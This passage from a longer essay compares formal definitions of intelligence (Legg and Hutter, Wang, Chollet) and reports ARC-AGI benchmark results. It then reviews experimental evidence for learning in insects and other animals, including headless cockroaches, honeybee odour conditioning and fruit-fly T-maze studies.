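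Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. For the same reason, no computer can run the best possible agent, which Hutter named AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that a good definition doesn't also have to be a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They wrote that this was not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true value step by step.

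The choice of weights is more open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt the weights is that an environment's simplicity has little to do with its importance. A meadow is extremely complicated to describe, so the environment bees live in would get almost no weight. The weights also depend on which computer the shortest programs are written for. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine. But even a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

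### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge

Since the 1990s, the AI researcher Pei Wang has defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems one meets. He uses "too few resources" to mean limited processing capacity and limited time, since new problems can come up at any moment. He uses "too little knowledge" to mean that the system must be open to problems nobody prepared it for. He would not call AIXI intelligent, because it considers every possible environment before every move.

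A program that sorts a list by a fixed procedure does not meet this definition, however fast it is, because it has everything it needs from the start. The chess program Stockfish works under a time limit and cannot search a whole game, but it does not meet the definition either, because it does not learn from its losses. A foraging bee has a tiny brain and cannot inspect every flower, and the flowers worth visiting change during the season. It adapts by learning, so it fits the definition well.

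Wang's definition describes when intelligence is needed but includes no numerical measure, so it can't be used to rank a bee against a dog. It also makes learning necessary for intelligence, because adapting here means using past experience to deal with what comes next.

### Chollet's formula

Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize an agent for built-in knowledge, but Chollet's penalizes both built-in knowledge and experience, because he argues that builders can increase a system's skill by giving it more of either. He defines intelligence as a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

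Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces, which is a frozen version of what the system can do at one task. For a neural network that plays games, the intelligent system is the procedure that trains the network. The finished network is only a skill program, as is the copy of the chess engine Stockfish that people download.

During training, the system meets a series of situations, responds to them and gets feedback. Then comes an evaluation, in which the skill program faces new situations and learns nothing more. The formula uses five quantities:

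- Task value (ω) is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Anyone who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives a high value to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.
- Skill (θ) is the average score that the skill program would get over all possible evaluations. In the simpler version of the formula, the person measuring sets a level of skill that counts as solving the task.
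- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the system as it was before training and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience (E) is the new and relevant information that the system received in training, in proportion to the length of the solution.

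Chollet defines the last three using the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do with K. Each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these. Chollet illustrates it with labeled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fit both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labeled "true". A program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, but that program is longer. The task is difficult in Chollet's sense because the simplest rule that fit the earlier points failed on the new one.

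When he measures experience, he counts only what is new to the learner. If a fast learner has all it needs after ten of a hundred training steps, only those ten count, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

One task then contributes ω × θ × GD / (P + E). The full formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system to the required skill level, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

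With skill and value both set to 1, three imaginary systems would score as follows:

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Ready-made expert | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

All three end up equally good at the task. The slow learner began with less knowledge than the quick one, which counts in its favor, but it needed three times as much experience. The expert had the whole solution built in, so the task has zero difficulty for it, though the same task may be hard for other systems.

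Chollet concludes that intelligence must involve learning, but not that any learning is enough. If a bee learns to visit one shade of blue and is then tested on exactly that shade, the task has zero difficulty by his measure, because the rule "go to this blue" worked perfectly in training and still does. The bee would score nothing, though most people would say it had learned. Foraging outdoors is harder because the light changes and no two flowers are identical, so a bee that copes with this would earn some credit.

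### Why the choice of tasks matters

The score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls a scope. No amount of training would bring a bee to the required skill in reading, cooking or playing cards, so it scores zero on each. If the scope has a thousand human tasks and the bee scores 1.0 on one and zero on the rest, its average is 0.001. If the scope instead has ten tasks from a bee's life, such as finding the way back to a good patch of flowers, and the same bee scores 0.5 on each, its average is 0.5. A person might do badly on the second scope, particularly on tasks that depend on ultraviolet light, which bees can see and people cannot.

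On Chollet's account, a bee's intelligence is always relative to a set of tasks, so how intelligent the formula rates a bee depends on which tasks someone picks. He does not regard this as a fault. He meant the formula to be useful to people trying to build human-like AI, and does not offer it as the one true definition.

A second difficulty in applying this definition to animals is that Chollet separates inborn knowledge about the world, which he counts as a prior, from inborn ways of learning, which he says are intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. Bees learn blue-violet unusually fast, and those new to foraging already prefer targets of about that colour. Their speed should lower their score if it comes from inborn knowledge about flowers, but raise it if it comes from a good way of learning colours. Experiments can show how fast bees learn each colour, but it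 is not obvious what experiment would decide whether the cause counts as knowledge or as a way of learning.

The formula also needs quantities that no program can calculate in general. Chollet thinks it impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full, so he would compare only systems with similar priors. He says the measure could include other kinds of efficiency, such as energy and risk efficiency, which he thinks matter a good deal for animals.

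### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test along these lines and published it with the formula. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, getting every cell right. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

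Chollet tried to hold the formula's other terms roughly steady in the test, so that the share of puzzles solved would reflect intelligence without anyone having to calculate the formula. To limit experience, he gave only a few examples of each rule. He also kept some puzzles private to make sure that they were new to the systems and their developers. He limited priors to what developmental psychologists think people know at birth or soon after, such as simple notions of number and shape, and the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

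ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, adopted the same definition of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. After ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This test uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the moves do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games are closer than the grid puzzles to what a bee does in an unfamiliar meadow, because the player has to go and find the information.

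When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder reported. By November the best ones had practically solved it. These are some of the scores, in per cent, in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
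| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

The three smaller models do well on the first set of puzzles but fail almost completely at the games. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently a different ability from discovering rules by acting, or at least much easier for these models.

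The best models are also efficient in the way that Chollet's definition requires. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. The model did less well by other measures of efficiency, such as cost, as one run of the test used nearly $19,000 of computing.

Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. With software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings, Sol solved all six levels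 of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 also came from the more generous set-up. A learner that cannot remember what it has just tried cannot show how well it learns, which is also a problem in testing animals.

Smaller systems have also improved. In the foundation's yearly contest, entries must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

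We can be less certain how intelligent these results make the models by Chollet's own formula. The puzzles require few priors, but a system can bring more. The large models have trained on enormous amounts of text, images and code, and their developers have known the format of the grid puzzles since 2019. All of this counts as priors to the extent that it contains part of the solution. Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, which would exclude nearly every model in the table. However, the games the models solved were unfamiliar, and his formula deducts very little for knowledge irrelevant to the task. Nobody knows how much of the models' knowledge is relevant, so their efficiency in Chollet's full sense remains unclear despite their evident skill.

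*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one open contest entry learns. The system, which scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules of a game. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, along with code it can reuse. The underlying model does not train on the test games, so what the system learns about a game is held only in its notes and the text it is currently processing. Without these, it would have to start again.

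## What counts as learning, and how it is proved

Loeb, Bethe and Yerkes disagreed about crabs and worms partly because they had different ideas of learning, and partly because the experiments were easy to misread. In *Comparative Physiology*, a review of research on invertebrates, McConnell (1966) thought it very unlikely that everyone would ever agree on a definition of learning, and instead listed types of learning, roughly from simplest to most complex.

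### Types of learning

In habituation, an animal gradually stops responding to something harmless that keeps happening. Hissing cockroaches hiss when disturbed. In *Habituation but not classical conditioning of the disturbance hiss of the hissing cockroach*, Varnon (2025) touched them repeatedly near the rear of the body, and they hissed less and less.

Sensitisation has the opposite effect, with a strong stimulus making the animal respond more readily to others. A blowfly that has drunk enough water ignores any more, but for a short time after tasting sugar it will stick out its feeding tube at plain water.

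In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event goes with another. In *Cockroaches Show Individuality in Learning and Memory During Classical and Operant Conditioning*, researchers harnessed cockroaches and gave them an odour followed by sugar solution. The cockroaches began to move their mouthparts in response to the odour. The researchers counted only movements in the first three seconds, before the sugar arrived.

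In operant conditioning, an animal learns that its own action brings a result. *PKC in motorneurons underlies self-learning, a form of motor learning in Drosophila* describes a device that holds a fruit fly in place and measures which way it tries to turn. Heat comes on when the fly tries to turn one way and goes off when it tries to turn the other. Flies learn to favour the direction that keeps the heat off.

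Reversal means learning the opposite of what was learned before. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, cites an experiment in which cockroaches learned to choose one arm of a Y-shaped maze. When the experimenter made the other arm the correct one, the cockroaches did considerably worse on the first day than they had at the start of the original training.

In second-order conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a new cue because it was paired with a cue the animal had already learned. If a fruit fly has learned to associate one smell with a shock, it will also avoid a new smell after the new smell has been presented just before the first, even though the new smell was never paired with a shock.

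An animal can also learn across a time gap, which requires it to retain some trace of the earlier event. According to *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae*, even fruit fly larvae can link two stimuli that do not overlap.

The most demanding type is learning a relational rule, such as "choose the one that matches", which applies even to things the animal has never seen. Honeybees can learn this rule.

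The order is only approximate. Operant conditioning isn't always harder than classical conditioning, for example, and a long time gap can make a simple association hard to learn.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

An association usually grows quickly at first and then levels off. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this by proposing that an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that it did not predict it. In its simplest form, their rule is:

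ΔV = α × (λ − V)

- V is the associative strength, or how strongly the animal expects the outcome.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is 1 if the sugar comes and 0 if it does not.
- α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more noticeable cue or a stronger reward.
- ΔV is the change in V on one trial.

Suppose a bee with a learning rate of 0.3 finds sugar on blue paper three times:

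| Trial | V before | Gap (λ − V) | Change (0.3 × gap) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

If there is no sugar on the fourth visit, the change is 0.3 × (0 − 0.66), or about −0.20, and V falls to 0.46.

When several cues occur together, V in the formula is the sum of their strengths. If the experimenter adds a lemon scent to the blue paper after the third trial, the gap is only 0.34, so the scent gains about 0.10 on its first trial instead of 0.30. If the bee already expected the sugar fully, the scent would gain nothing, no matter how often it came with sugar. The psychologist Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats.

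The rule does not represent time within a trial, so it cannot explain why a delay between cue and outcome makes learning harder. It also gets second-order conditioning wrong. When the new smell and the old one occur together without a shock, λ is 0 and the old smell's strength is high, so the new smell should gain a negative strength, but flies come to avoid it.

### Which type a learning criterion could require

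Anyone who judges intelligence by the ability to learn has to decide which of these types count. Habituation is the least demanding. It can last, and it comes from the individual's own experience, but even single-celled animals show something like it. Sensitisation is often only temporary arousal, which does not count as learning, but there are exceptions. McConnell writes that if a dog has been shocked in a harness, simply putting it back in the harness two or more years later can change how it responds to a light. He regards this as primitive but real learning.

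Association is the most common criterion for learning. Loeb required it, and many behaviourists in McConnell's time considered classical conditioning the simplest form of true learning. Machines can meet this criterion easily, because a device that stores a single number and updates it by the Rescorla–Wagner rule would pass.

Many insects pass tests of learning. In a review of learning in insects, Hollis and Guillette (2015) list experiments on nearly half of the 30 insect orders, including work on silverfish, damselflies and fleas. They knew of none on termites, earwigs or stick insects.

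A criterion that required reversal learning would exclude anything that cannot revise what it has learned. One that required learning relational rules would include bees but leave the status of most other insects uncertain, because researchers have tested few of them for this ability.

### What can pass for learning

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike complained that the evidence about animal minds came mostly from anecdotes. People enjoy finding intelligence in animals, he wrote, and report only their best moments. Dogs get lost all the time without anyone noticing, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads. Thorndike instead shut hungry cats in boxes they could open with a simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord, and timed their escapes over repeated trials.

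Even when an animal's behaviour changes steadily from trial to trial, the cause may not be learning:

| Other explanation | How it can look like learning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Tired muscles make a response fade, as in habituation | Present a different stimulus, which a tired animal would also ignore |
| Sensory adaptation | The sense organ becomes less sensitive for a while | Test again after it has recovered |
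| Arousal | Sugar or a shock makes the animal react to everything | Give other animals the same cues and rewards, but unpaired (at separate times) |
| Maturation | A young animal improves as it grows | Compare it with unpaired or yoked animals of the same age |
| Inborn preference | The animal liked the rewarded cue all along | Train a second group with the cues swapped |
| Detecting the reward | The animal sees or smells the food itself | Test without reward |
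| Effects of the reward or shock itself | Shocks alone change how the animal moves | Use yoked animals, which get the same shocks whatever they do |

When the smell and the sugar are presented unpaired, the animal may learn that the smell means no sugar is coming. To avoid this, some psychologists present the two at random, which they call a truly random control. But Kremer (1968), in *Pavlovian conditioning and the random control procedure*, found in pilot work that even this control could suppress the animals' responses.

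In 1912 Yerkes concluded that earthworms can learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze. According to *Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis* (2014), researchers in the 1970s determined that his worms had probably been responding to chemicals. The 500 worms in Prague that Shipley described crawled through the same kind of passage, so the same explanation might apply to them. In the fruit fly experiment with heat, researchers guard against such errors by punishing left turns in some flies and right turns in others, and by testing every fly with the heat off.

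Comparing trained animals with an untrained group is not always enough to prove learning. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, half the flies in each group of 32 were trained to avoid shocks in a Y-shaped maze. The other half explored the same maze under the same conditions without shocks. This comparison rules out ageing and the time of day as explanations for a difference between the two halves, but not the general effects of being shocked.

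Yoked animals can rule out those effects. *Learning Spatial Aversion Is Sensory-Specific in the Hematophagous Insect Rhodnius prolixus* describes training a blood-sucking bug to avoid places by shaking it when it entered them. Yoked bugs, which were shaken at random times, behaved like untrained ones. For example, they still went to the warm side of the arena, as these bugs naturally do.

Experiments can also fail to detect learning. In *Rest Is Required to Learn an Appetitively-Reinforced Operant Task in Drosophila*, researchers rewarded fruit flies with sugar for turning one way. The 8 flies out of 103 that rested early in the experiment learned to do this, but the 94 restless flies did not, and averaging the results of all the flies could easily have hidden the learning. The choice of response matters too. Varnon failed to teach hissing cockroaches to connect a smell with being touched,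 though other cockroaches readily connect a smell with sugar. McConnell warns that even two people who agree on a definition may disagree about a result if one measures how fast a response grows and the other measures how long it lasts without reward.

### Horridge's headless cockroaches

Some insects can walk, and turn themselves over, after losing their heads. Horridge (1962), in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, inferred that the nerve cord controls the legs locally. The cord is a chain of ganglia, which are clusters of about a thousand neurons each. He wanted to know whether it could also learn. Reep (1978), in *Neuronal Pathways Involved in Transfer of Information Related to Leg Position Learning*, describes the procedure, which later researchers followed with few changes:

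1. The experimenter matches two cockroaches for size and activity, removes their heads and fixes each above its own dish of salt water, with a wire on one leg.
2. For about 30 minutes, both animals get shocks, about three a second, whenever the first animal's leg drops far enough for the wire to touch the water. The shocks stop for both when the first animal lifts its leg.
3. After a rest of 10 or 15 minutes, each animal gets shocks only when its own leg drops.

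The first animal usually raises its leg within five to ten minutes. In the final stage it takes fewer shocks than its yoked partner. Both received the same shocks during training, but only the first always received them with its leg down, so Horridge concluded that it had learned to connect the shocks with the leg's position. He found a similar difference when he trained a front leg and tested a hind leg. Harris later found that training passed from the front legs to the middle legs through the nerve cord. Cutting the connection before training prevented this transfer, but cutting it afterwards did not remove the effect.

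### Church's objection

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that yoked designs can produce a difference between the groups even if no animal has learned anything. The trained animal can stop the shocks for both, but its partner cannot stop them at all. As an invented example, suppose that a cockroach's leg simply stays up after enough shocks, regardless of where the leg was when they came. Half of all cockroaches need 5 shocks and the other half need 20. Four pairings are then equally likely:

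| Trained animal needs | Partner needs | Shocks to each | Trained animal's leg | Partner's leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | up | up |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | up | down |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | up | up |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | up | up |

Every trained animal ends with its leg up, because the shocks continue until it lifts the leg. A quarter of the partners end with their legs down. Testing more cockroaches would only make this false difference look more certain.

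Sensitivity may also vary from moment to moment in the same animal. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, explains that a trained animal can end a shock quickly when it is more sensitive, while its partner has to endure it. Job tested only the argument about differences between animals, not the one about changes from moment to moment, by yoking two chicks to each trained one. The yoked chicks were later slower to learn to escape shocks. If the pattern of shocks had caused this, two chicks with the same pattern should have performed alike, but their results were unrelated.

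Church and a colleague applied the objection to headless cockroaches in 1976. One reply is that these animals can learn to hold a leg down as well as up. Willner gave cockroaches brief shocks whenever they lifted a leg out of the water. The shocks normally made the leg jerk upwards, but the trained animals kept it in the water for about 40 seconds a minute, 19 seconds more than their partners. Longer shocks worked better, but they also pushed the leg down by reflex, so Willner thought reflexes might explain the result.

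An experiment by Disterhoft and colleagues, which Reep describes, avoids the objection more directly. They gave three groups of cockroaches an identical series of shocks, with the leg held down in one group, held up in another and free in the third. No animal could control these shocks, so differences in sensitivity could not have affected how many each group received. In the test that followed, the animals whose legs had been held down received the fewest shocks. Another finding partly complicates this result. The animals whose legs had been held up did better than those whose legs had been free, but they should have done worst if the cockroaches had simply learned to avoid the position in which the shocks came.

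Experiments on rats support the same conclusion. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, trained the hind legs of rats whose spinal cords had been disconnected from the brain. The rats learned to keep a leg bent to avoid shocks. Yoked rats, which received the same shocks regardless of their leg position, did not. When the shocks started and stopped a tenth of a second after the leg moved, the rats failed to learn. If the shocks alone had raised the leg, so short a delay should hardly have mattered.

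### How long the nerve cord remembers

Learning has to last, and Willner doubted that Horridge's cockroaches remembered anything for long. When he retrained them to lift a leg 12 or 30 minutes later, they took fewer shocks than before, but he attributed this to the leg still hanging higher, which gave it less far to go. Cockroaches trained to lower a leg did no better when he retrained them after 15 minutes. He did find some sign of a shorter memory, because cockroaches trained to lift a leg immediately after being trained to lower it took an average of 128 shocks, compared with 68 after a 15-minute break. He kept an open mind on whether they had learned.

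Other methods give better evidence of lasting memory. Reep also reports work by Chen and colleagues, who gave cockroaches a weak pulse about a second before a stronger shock. Headless cockroaches learned to lift the leg at the weak pulse and remembered this for a day or two. Cockroaches that learned it before decapitation still remembered it fully up to three days after decapitation.

In *Conditioning of leg position in normal and mutant Drosophila*, Booker and Quinn (1981) trained more than 90 per cent of genetically normal headless fruit flies to lift a leg. Three kinds of mutant fly that are poor at learning smells also tended to do badly at this, which suggests that the nerve cord and the brain learn partly by the same means.

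A mouse's spinal cord can retain a learned response overnight. In an experiment the Japanese research institute RIKEN describes in *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, mice learned within ten minutes to hold up a hind leg without input from the brain. The next day the researchers swapped the roles of the trained mice and their yoked partners, and the trained mice still held their legs up. When they silenced a particular group of neurons in the cord, the mice behaved as if they had never learned.

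### Learning without a brain

These results are a problem for Romanes. His example of movement without mind was a man with a broken back whose foot moved when tickled, but by his own test, a spinal cord cut off from the brain has a mind.

If whatever can learn is intelligent, then a headless cockroach is intelligent, because it can still learn. One could object that the headless body is only a damaged part of an animal and that intelligence belongs to the whole, but then intelligence depends on something besides learning.

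Speed of learning is not a safe guide to intelligence either. Several researchers reported that headless cockroaches learned the leg task faster than intact ones, and that a single isolated ganglion learned it faster still, but a cockroach does not become more intelligent when it loses its head. Willner suspected that the headless animals held their legs at a different height. When Chen used weak pulses, the intact cockroaches learned more readily.

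The brain's contribution is clearer in the range of things an animal can learn. The nerve cords in these experiments learned where to hold a leg or when to lift it. Intact cockroaches can learn a maze and remember it for several weeks, according to work Willner cites. A criterion that required an animal to learn many kinds of things could therefore include the cockroach and exclude its nerve cord.

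## Association in bees and flies

The experiments on headless cockroaches are hard to interpret because the training shocks could have raised the animals' legs directly. Most research on learning in whole insects relies on two other experiments, which make it easier to tell learning from the other effects of training. In one, honeybees learn to associate a smell with sugar, and in the other, fruit flies learn to associate a smell with an electric shock.

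### Teaching a honeybee a smell

A hungry honeybee extends its proboscis, the tube it drinks through, when sugar solution touches its antennae. This response is innate, and most smells do not trigger it. In 1961 the researcher Kimihisa Takeda paired a smell with sugar, and after a few repetitions the smell alone made bees extend the proboscis.

Takeda's evidence was weak by today's standards. Giurfa and Sandoz (2012), in *Invertebrate learning and memory*, report that he left complete records for only five bees trained with one odour and seven with another, and that he ran no control groups. In 1983 Jeff Bitterman, Randolf Menzel and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples and proper controls, and their version became the standard.

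Matsumoto, Menzel and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting olfactory classical conditioning of the proboscis extension response in honey bees*, describe the procedure in enough detail for a newcomer to try it:

1. Catch foraging bees as they leave the hive, chill them on ice for a few minutes until they stop moving, and strap each one into a small tube so that only its antennae and mouthparts can move.
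2. Feed the bees their fill and leave them overnight, so that they get used to the tubes and are about equally hungry the next day.
3. Place one bee in front of an air extractor. After 25 seconds, blow an odour over its antennae for four seconds, using a syringe that contains scented filter paper.
4. Three seconds after the odour starts, touch the antennae and then the proboscis with a toothpick dipped in sugar solution, and let the bee drink for three seconds.
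5. Do the same with the other bees in turn, so that each gets five trials about ten minutes apart.
6. An hour after the last trial, present the odour without sugar, and also an odour the bee has not met in training.

The experimenter records whether the bee extends its proboscis in the three seconds before the sugar arrives. A second group of bees gets the same number of odours and sugar rewards, but with the odour and sugar five minutes apart. These unpaired bees go into the apparatus ten times instead of five, so the trained bees get five extra visits, in which nothing happens, to equalise the number.

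In the 1983 experiment, about 80 per cent of the paired bees responded to the odour within three trials, while the unpaired bees showed no increase. *DNA methylation mediates neural processing after odor learning in the honeybee* reports a similar result over six trials, with paired bees responding to the odour on an average of 4.5 trials and unpaired bees on 0.15. Five is about the most to expect from the paired bees, since they had no reason to respond on the first trial.

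Matsumoto and colleagues trained 92 bees and gave another 98 the unpaired treatment. Half the bees in each group had one odour and half had the other, in case one was easier to learn. An hour later the trained bees responded far more to the odour they had been trained on than to the new one, which showed that they had not simply learned to respond to a puff of air.

Bitterman's team also tested whether the bees were learning that sticking out the proboscis earned them sugar. They withheld the sugar whenever a bee extended its proboscis to the odour, and the bees still learned to respond to the odour. The learning was therefore classical conditioning, in which an old reflex acquires a new trigger, rather than the bee working out a new way to get food.

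Matsumoto and colleagues point out that individual bees tend to change in a single step, even though group averages suggest gradual learning. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* puts the share of bees that respond after one pairing at 40 to 60 per cent, with little further increase after three or four trials. The group average therefore rises smoothly because different bees learn at different times.

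### How long bees remember

After one trial pairing an odour with sugar, a bee responds strongly to the odour for a minute or two, less strongly after about three minutes, and strongly again from about seven minutes until the next day. Giurfa and Sandoz explain the early peak mostly as arousal from the sugar. An experimenter who tested bees only in the first two minutes might mistake this arousal for learning. The later response is specific to the trained odour.

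After three trials ten minutes apart, the memory lasts for several days and sometimes weeks. Bees remember less well when the trials are only a minute apart. Memories that last three days or more usually require the bee's cells to switch on genes and make new proteins, so they involve a physical change in the brain. *Olfactory coding in honeybees* adds that bees can form this kind of memory after a single trial, and that classifying memories by their duration is unreliable.

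Ants can learn even faster. *Ants learn fast and do not forget* describes experiments on *Formica fusca*, a common black ant, in which one rewarded trial produced a memory that the ants still had 72 hours later. Ants given six trials did no better than those given one. The ants also kept searching for the reward through many unrewarded trials.

### Beyond a simple sum

The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes the rising part of the bee's learning curve well, but does less well when two odours occur together. It predicts blocking, the effect Kamin found in rats, but researchers disagreed for years about whether this happens in bees. Giurfa and Sandoz report a test of about 1,000 bees that used four odours in all 24 possible arrangements, only four of which produced blocking. The rule's central idea, that animals learn from outcomes they did not predict, has more support in crickets (Chittka, Giurfa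 and Riffell, 2019, *The Mechanisms of Insect Cognition*).

Bees can also learn that odour A means sugar and odour B means sugar, but that A and B together mean no sugar. If a bee simply added up the strengths of the two odours, it would respond to the mixture more than to either alone:

V(AB) = V(A) + V(B) = 1 + 1 = 2

To solve the problem, the bee has to treat the mixture as more than its parts. One theory adds a term U for whatever is unique to the mixture. If each smell has a strength of 1 and U has a strength of −2, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the bee does not respond. Giurfa and Sandoz report that a version of this theory fitted the bees' behaviour best. The bee still learns by association in this theory, but it can learn about combinations as well as single smells.

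### Flies in a T-shaped maze

In *Classical conditioning and retention in normal and mutant Drosophila melanogaster*, Tully and Quinn (1985) put flies, in groups of about 150, into a tube with a copper grid on its inner wall. They drew one odour through the tube for a minute while giving the flies 12 short electric shocks. After half a minute of fresh air, they drew in a second odour for a minute without shocks.

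They then moved the flies to a junction between two tubes, with one odour coming from each. The flies had two minutes to choose under a dim red light. Tully and Quinn then closed off the tubes, anaesthetised the flies and counted them. Beforehand they had adjusted the strengths of the two odours until untrained flies divided equally between them.

The method has changed little in forty years. Okray, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila*, use about 100 flies at a time, still with 12 shocks and a two-minute choice, but they 3D-print the maze. Researchers can also use the apparatus to teach flies to approach an odour paired with sugar.

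Researchers summarise the result as a performance index:

PI = (flies that avoid the shocked odour − flies that go towards it) ÷ all flies that choose

If 90 flies avoid the odour paired with shocks and 10 go towards it, the index is (90 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.8. An even split gives 0 and complete avoidance gives 1. A negative score means most flies went towards the shock-paired odour. Some laboratories multiply the result by 100, as in *Functional characterization of dopamine transporter in vivo using Drosophila melanogaster behavioral assays*.

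An index of 0.8 means that 90 per cent of the flies avoided the odour. This could happen if 80 flies in a group of 100 always avoided it and the other 20 chose at random. The index would be the same, on average, if every fly had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it. When William Quinn and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the experiment in 1974, they concluded that all the flies in a group were equally likely to avoid the odour.

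A complete experiment requires a second group of flies, for which the other odour comes with the shocks. Suppose that untrained flies slightly dislike odour A, so that 60 out of 100 avoid it:

| Shocked odour | Avoid it if they learn nothing | Index | Avoid it if they learn | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 | 95 | 0.9 |
| B | 40 | −0.2 | 85 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.8 |

An experimenter who tested only the first group would find an index of 0.2 in flies that had learned nothing. Averaging the two groups cancels the inborn preference.

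Tully and Quinn's flies scored 0.89 after one round of training. About 93 per cent avoided the odour paired with shock, 4 per cent avoided the other one and 3 per cent stayed in the middle. The score is the difference between the first two groups divided by all the flies, including those that made no choice. Leaving those out would raise it to about 0.92. Training for up to five rounds did not change the score, so the flies had learned as much as the test could detect after one minute of shocks. In the 1974 version of the test, only about two thirds of flies avoided the shock-paired odour, which corresponds to a score of about 0.33.

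Tully and Quinn also tried the odours alone, the shocks alone, and odours and shocks at separate times. These treatments slightly reduced the flies' avoidance of both odours equally, so they did not affect the index. Flies shocked just before the odour did not learn the association. They learned it only when the odour came with the shock or shortly before it.

The memory faded gradually over seven hours but was still detectable after a day. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* cites an experiment in which flies remembered an odour for up to 14 days after a single shock, as long as the surroundings in training and testing were exactly the same.

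### Dunce and rutabaga

In the 1970s researchers used the earlier version of the maze to search for flies that learned poorly because of a mutation in a single gene. They called the first mutant *dunce*, and others *rutabaga*, *turnip*, *cabbage* and *amnesiac*. The *dunce* flies could smell the odours, felt the shocks and otherwise behaved more or less normally, so problems with sensation or movement did not explain their poor learning.

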